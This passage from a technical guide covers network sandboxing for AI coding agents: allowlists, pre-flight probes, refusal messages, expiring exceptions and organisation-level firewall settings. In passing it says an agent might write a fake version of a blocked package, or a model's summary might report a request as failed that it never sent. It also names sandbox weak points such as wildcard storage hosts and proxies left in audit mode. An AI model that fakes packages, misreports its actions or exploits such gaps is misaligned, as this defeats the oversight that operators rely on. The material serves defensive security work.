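|---|---|---|---|
| npm's registry | 1,240 | `npm ci` | Allow in setup |
| Private registry | 12 | `npm ci` | Allow in setup |
| Browser download host | 3 | `npx playwright install` | Allow in setup |
| Linux package servers | 85 | `apt-get install` | Allow in setup |
| Font service | 310 | Browser tests | Save the font in the repository |
| Build tool's telemetry | 45 | `npm run build` | Turn telemetry off |
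| Unfamiliar file host | 1 | One package's install script | Find out what it downloads |

The number of requests to a host is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the allowlist. The font service gets far more traffic than the browser's download host, but the tests don't need it. The single request to an unfamiliar host deserves the most attention because it could be downloading a harmless binary or be a sign of a malicious package.

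Before agents start work, the company can also test the policy by running the build and tests for each of its last 20 merged pull requests under the new rules. Davidovich and colleagues found that a similar check predicts where agents will struggle. They ran each benchmark task's reference solution under their strictest policy, which restricts files and privileges as well as the network. On the 50 tasks where the solution still passed unchanged, the policy reduced the agents' success rate only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On 32 others, which needed a rewritten solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its unrestricted level.

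Time limits should also be based on runs under the new policy. In that study, even successful runs took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens under the strictest policy. A limit based on runs with open network access could cut off tasks that were about to finish.

The company then switches the proxy from logging to blocking. Somebody has to confirm that the switch happened, because a proxy left in logging mode causes no noticeable failures.

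### Three kinds of probe

Davidovich and colleagues check every sandbox before the agent starts with a set of small tests called pre-flight probes:

- **Direct probes** attempt operations that the policy forbids. Each attempt must fail.
- **Adversarial probes** try known ways round the restrictions. These must fail too.
- **Enablement probes** carry out operations that the policy permits. These must succeed.

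A direct probe for the web service could contact a test server that the company owns and has left off the list. Another machine should confirm that the server is running, or an outage will look like a successful block. The probe should also check the type of error, because a timeout could have many causes other than a block. In Davidovich and colleagues' system, a request for a blocked domain returns the web error code 403, while an attempt to bypass the proxy fails with "connection refused".

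Adversarial probes test whether the list is enforced. They can cover only the bypasses someone has thought of, so the company should add a probe whenever a vendor or researcher reports a new weakness that applies to its setup.

Enablement probes are easy to neglect, because a sandbox that blocks everything passes all the other tests. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) describes a case of blocking too much. After a change to a default configuration, agent jobs in new or uncustomised projects couldn't start with the sandbox on, because they needed a WebSocket (a web connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages) and the sandbox's egress proxy didn't support one. Enablement probes should therefore use the same kinds of connection as the real work. For the web service, one probe should load a page of the application in the browser and another send a query to the model.

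If a required probe fails, Davidovich and colleagues discard the run as an infrastructure error, without counting it against the agent, and start again in a fresh sandbox. The run also doesn't go ahead if the system can't put a restriction in place. The probes delete their temporary files and verify the deletion before the agent begins.

Outside a benchmark, this rule keeps a developer from blaming the agent for failures caused by a broken sandbox. But the company should still count the discarded runs. If one sandbox in ten fails its probes, something is wrong with the platform, even if every replacement works.

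These probes show that specific restrictions are active, but not how well a policy would withstand a determined attacker. Davidovich and colleagues say that their study measures the drawbacks of the restrictions rather than how much security they provide.

### How often to run the probes

Arctic-SWE's start-up check, described in the section on full access, tests only the cloud metadata address. A check this small is practical at large scale. Liu and colleagues gave each training attempt its own container and kept 252 containers running at once on one machine's spare capacity.

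Every sandbox in a fleet needs a check, because spot checks miss rare faults. Suppose one sandbox in 1,000 starts without its firewall rule. A laboratory that starts 5,000 a day would have about five sandboxes without the rule each day, but a test of 100 chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one.

The company with the web service needs less testing. It can run the full set of probes after any change to the policy, the container image or the agent program, and run one direct probe and one enablement probe at the start of each task. The library's maintainer mostly relies on the vendor, but can still occasionally try to reach an unlisted site from the agent's sandbox.

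### A test that prints its own evidence

Probes have to run where the agent's commands run, with the same privileges. On GitLab, this rules out the `setup_script`, which runs before the sandbox starts. A probe there could reach a forbidden host even if the sandbox works.

GitLab's guide to checking its sandbox uses a test flow, an agent job that only tests the rules and prints the evidence. GitLab recommends testing because the rules are easy to get wrong and an unprotected flow can appear to run normally, apart from a warning in the job log.

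A company can build a similar test for any agent. The log should contain the raw output of each command, including the error code, so that a reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's summary, which might list a request as failed when the model never sent it.

A test for GitLab should also check the destinations that no project can remove. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, these include `host.docker.internal`, which usually resolves to the machine hosting the container. The agent could therefore reach any service listening on that machine. A company that finds such a service should move it or require a login for it.

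### Refusals that explain themselves

If a firewall silently drops a request, the program that sent it keeps waiting. A tool with a 60-second timeout that makes three attempts will hang for three minutes per host. An immediate error avoids the wait, but an agent may still keep trying if it doesn't know why the request failed. That may partly explain the repeated network refusals in Davidovich and colleagues' experiments, where the proxy returned only an error code. By comparison, runs that hit a privilege restriction averaged only 1.4 refusals.

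A more useful refusal for the web service would look like this:

```
403 Blocked by policy web-service-agent
Host: files.example.com
Reason: the network is closed during the agent phase
Next step: name the missing package in your report and stop
```

The agent may not see the full message, because many tools show only the error code when a proxy refuses a tunnel for encrypted traffic. The agent's instructions should therefore state the same rule.

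People also need to see which requests the policy blocked. Copilot's pull-request warnings, announced in July 2025 (GitHub, 2025), show each blocked request alongside the code it may explain. If a warning names a blocked package and the change adds a file with the same name, the agent may have written a fake version of the package.

Refusal counts can also show that a policy doesn't fit the work. In the Davidovich study, at least one action was blocked in 14.4% of runs on tasks whose reference solution still worked, compared with 51.6% of runs on tasks that needed a new solution. In the second group, failed runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. The blocks may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already failing has more time to attempt blocked actions. Half of all blocked actions came from five tasks, so a company may be able to remove much of the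 noise from its log by investigating the few tasks with the most blocked actions.

### Exceptions that expire

A project eventually needs a host that isn't on the list. The web service's developers might need a payment company's test server for two weeks while they replace the checkout page. If they add the host and forget to remove it, the agent will still be able to contact it next year.

Each exception should have an owner, a reason, a phase and an end date. GitLab keeps a project's exceptions in `agent-config.yml`. According to GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*, branch protection and merge request approvals guard this file. The review matters because a change to the file affects more people than the one who commits it, as GitLab warns.

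GitLab's `network_policy` settings include lists of allowed and denied domains, but no field for an expiry date. A team can put the date in a comment beside each entry and have a weekly job propose removing expired entries. The owner then has to justify keeping the host, so removal doesn't depend on someone else noticing an outdated entry.

An urgent exception shouldn't need a week of approvals, or developers will look for ways to avoid the process. One reviewer could approve a host for 24 hours, with a fuller review if the project needs access for longer.

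### Rules for a whole organisation

A company with 200 repositories can't rely on every team to set its own policy well. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes controls, added in April, that let an organisation's administrators turn the firewall on everywhere, turn the recommended allowlist on or off, add hosts for all repositories, and decide whether repositories may add their own. By default, each repository makes these choices itself, so there is no common policy until an administrator sets one. GitHub warns that turning the firewall off lets Copilot connect to any host.

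GitLab offers two modes for combining central and project rules. In flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's allowed domains to the administrator's list, and the project can turn on GitLab's recommended domains even if the administrator left them off. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's allowed domains, so the project can only tighten the central policy by blocking more hosts.

Strict mode can widen access for other projects. When the web service needs the payment company's test server, the administrator has to add it to the central list, which gives every project under that list access too. After 50 such requests, each project can contact 50 hosts that it doesn't need. The central list can hold 500 domains, so the limit won't stop this for a long time.

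Flexible mode with careful review of each project's file is better when projects need very different hosts. Strict mode is better when projects are similar and need few exceptions, or when nobody has time to review the files. A laboratory's fleet should have strict rules and its own top-level group, so that exceptions for ordinary projects never apply to it.

Both modes depend on the sandbox starting, so GitLab recommends restricting traffic at the machine or cluster that runs the job as well.

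### Signs that a list has grown too broad

The clearest sign that a policy is too permissive is a rule that allows everything. Such a rule can be hard to spot when several policies apply to one sandbox. Docker gives the example of an administrator who selects both the "Open" and "Balanced" policies. "Open" already permits every destination, so the long list of allowed destinations in "Balanced" has no effect, and only explicit deny rules still block anything. A reviewer should therefore check the combined rules, and a direct probe will catch the mistake if the reviewer misses it.

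Other entries are too broad because strangers can store data on the host, a problem covered in the section on allowlists. For example, GitLab's recommended domains include `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. GitLab warns that the list could be used for exfiltration and leaves it off by default. If the web service's list has a wildcard like this, someone should ask which single address the build uses.

An entry is usually safe to remove if no build has used it for 90 days, or if its owner has left and nobody can explain its purpose. If removing it breaks a build, the team can identify that build from the refusal log and restore the entry with a new owner and date.

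A log with no refusals can also be a warning. Occasional blocked requests are normal in the web service's closed agent phase, because build tools check for updates and agents try to install packages. If the refusals suddenly stop, the team may have fixed the last tool that was causing them, or somebody may have added a wildcard, left the proxy in audit mode or moved the sandboxes to a network that bypasses it. Rerunning the direct probes takes a few seconds and shows whether the rule still holds.
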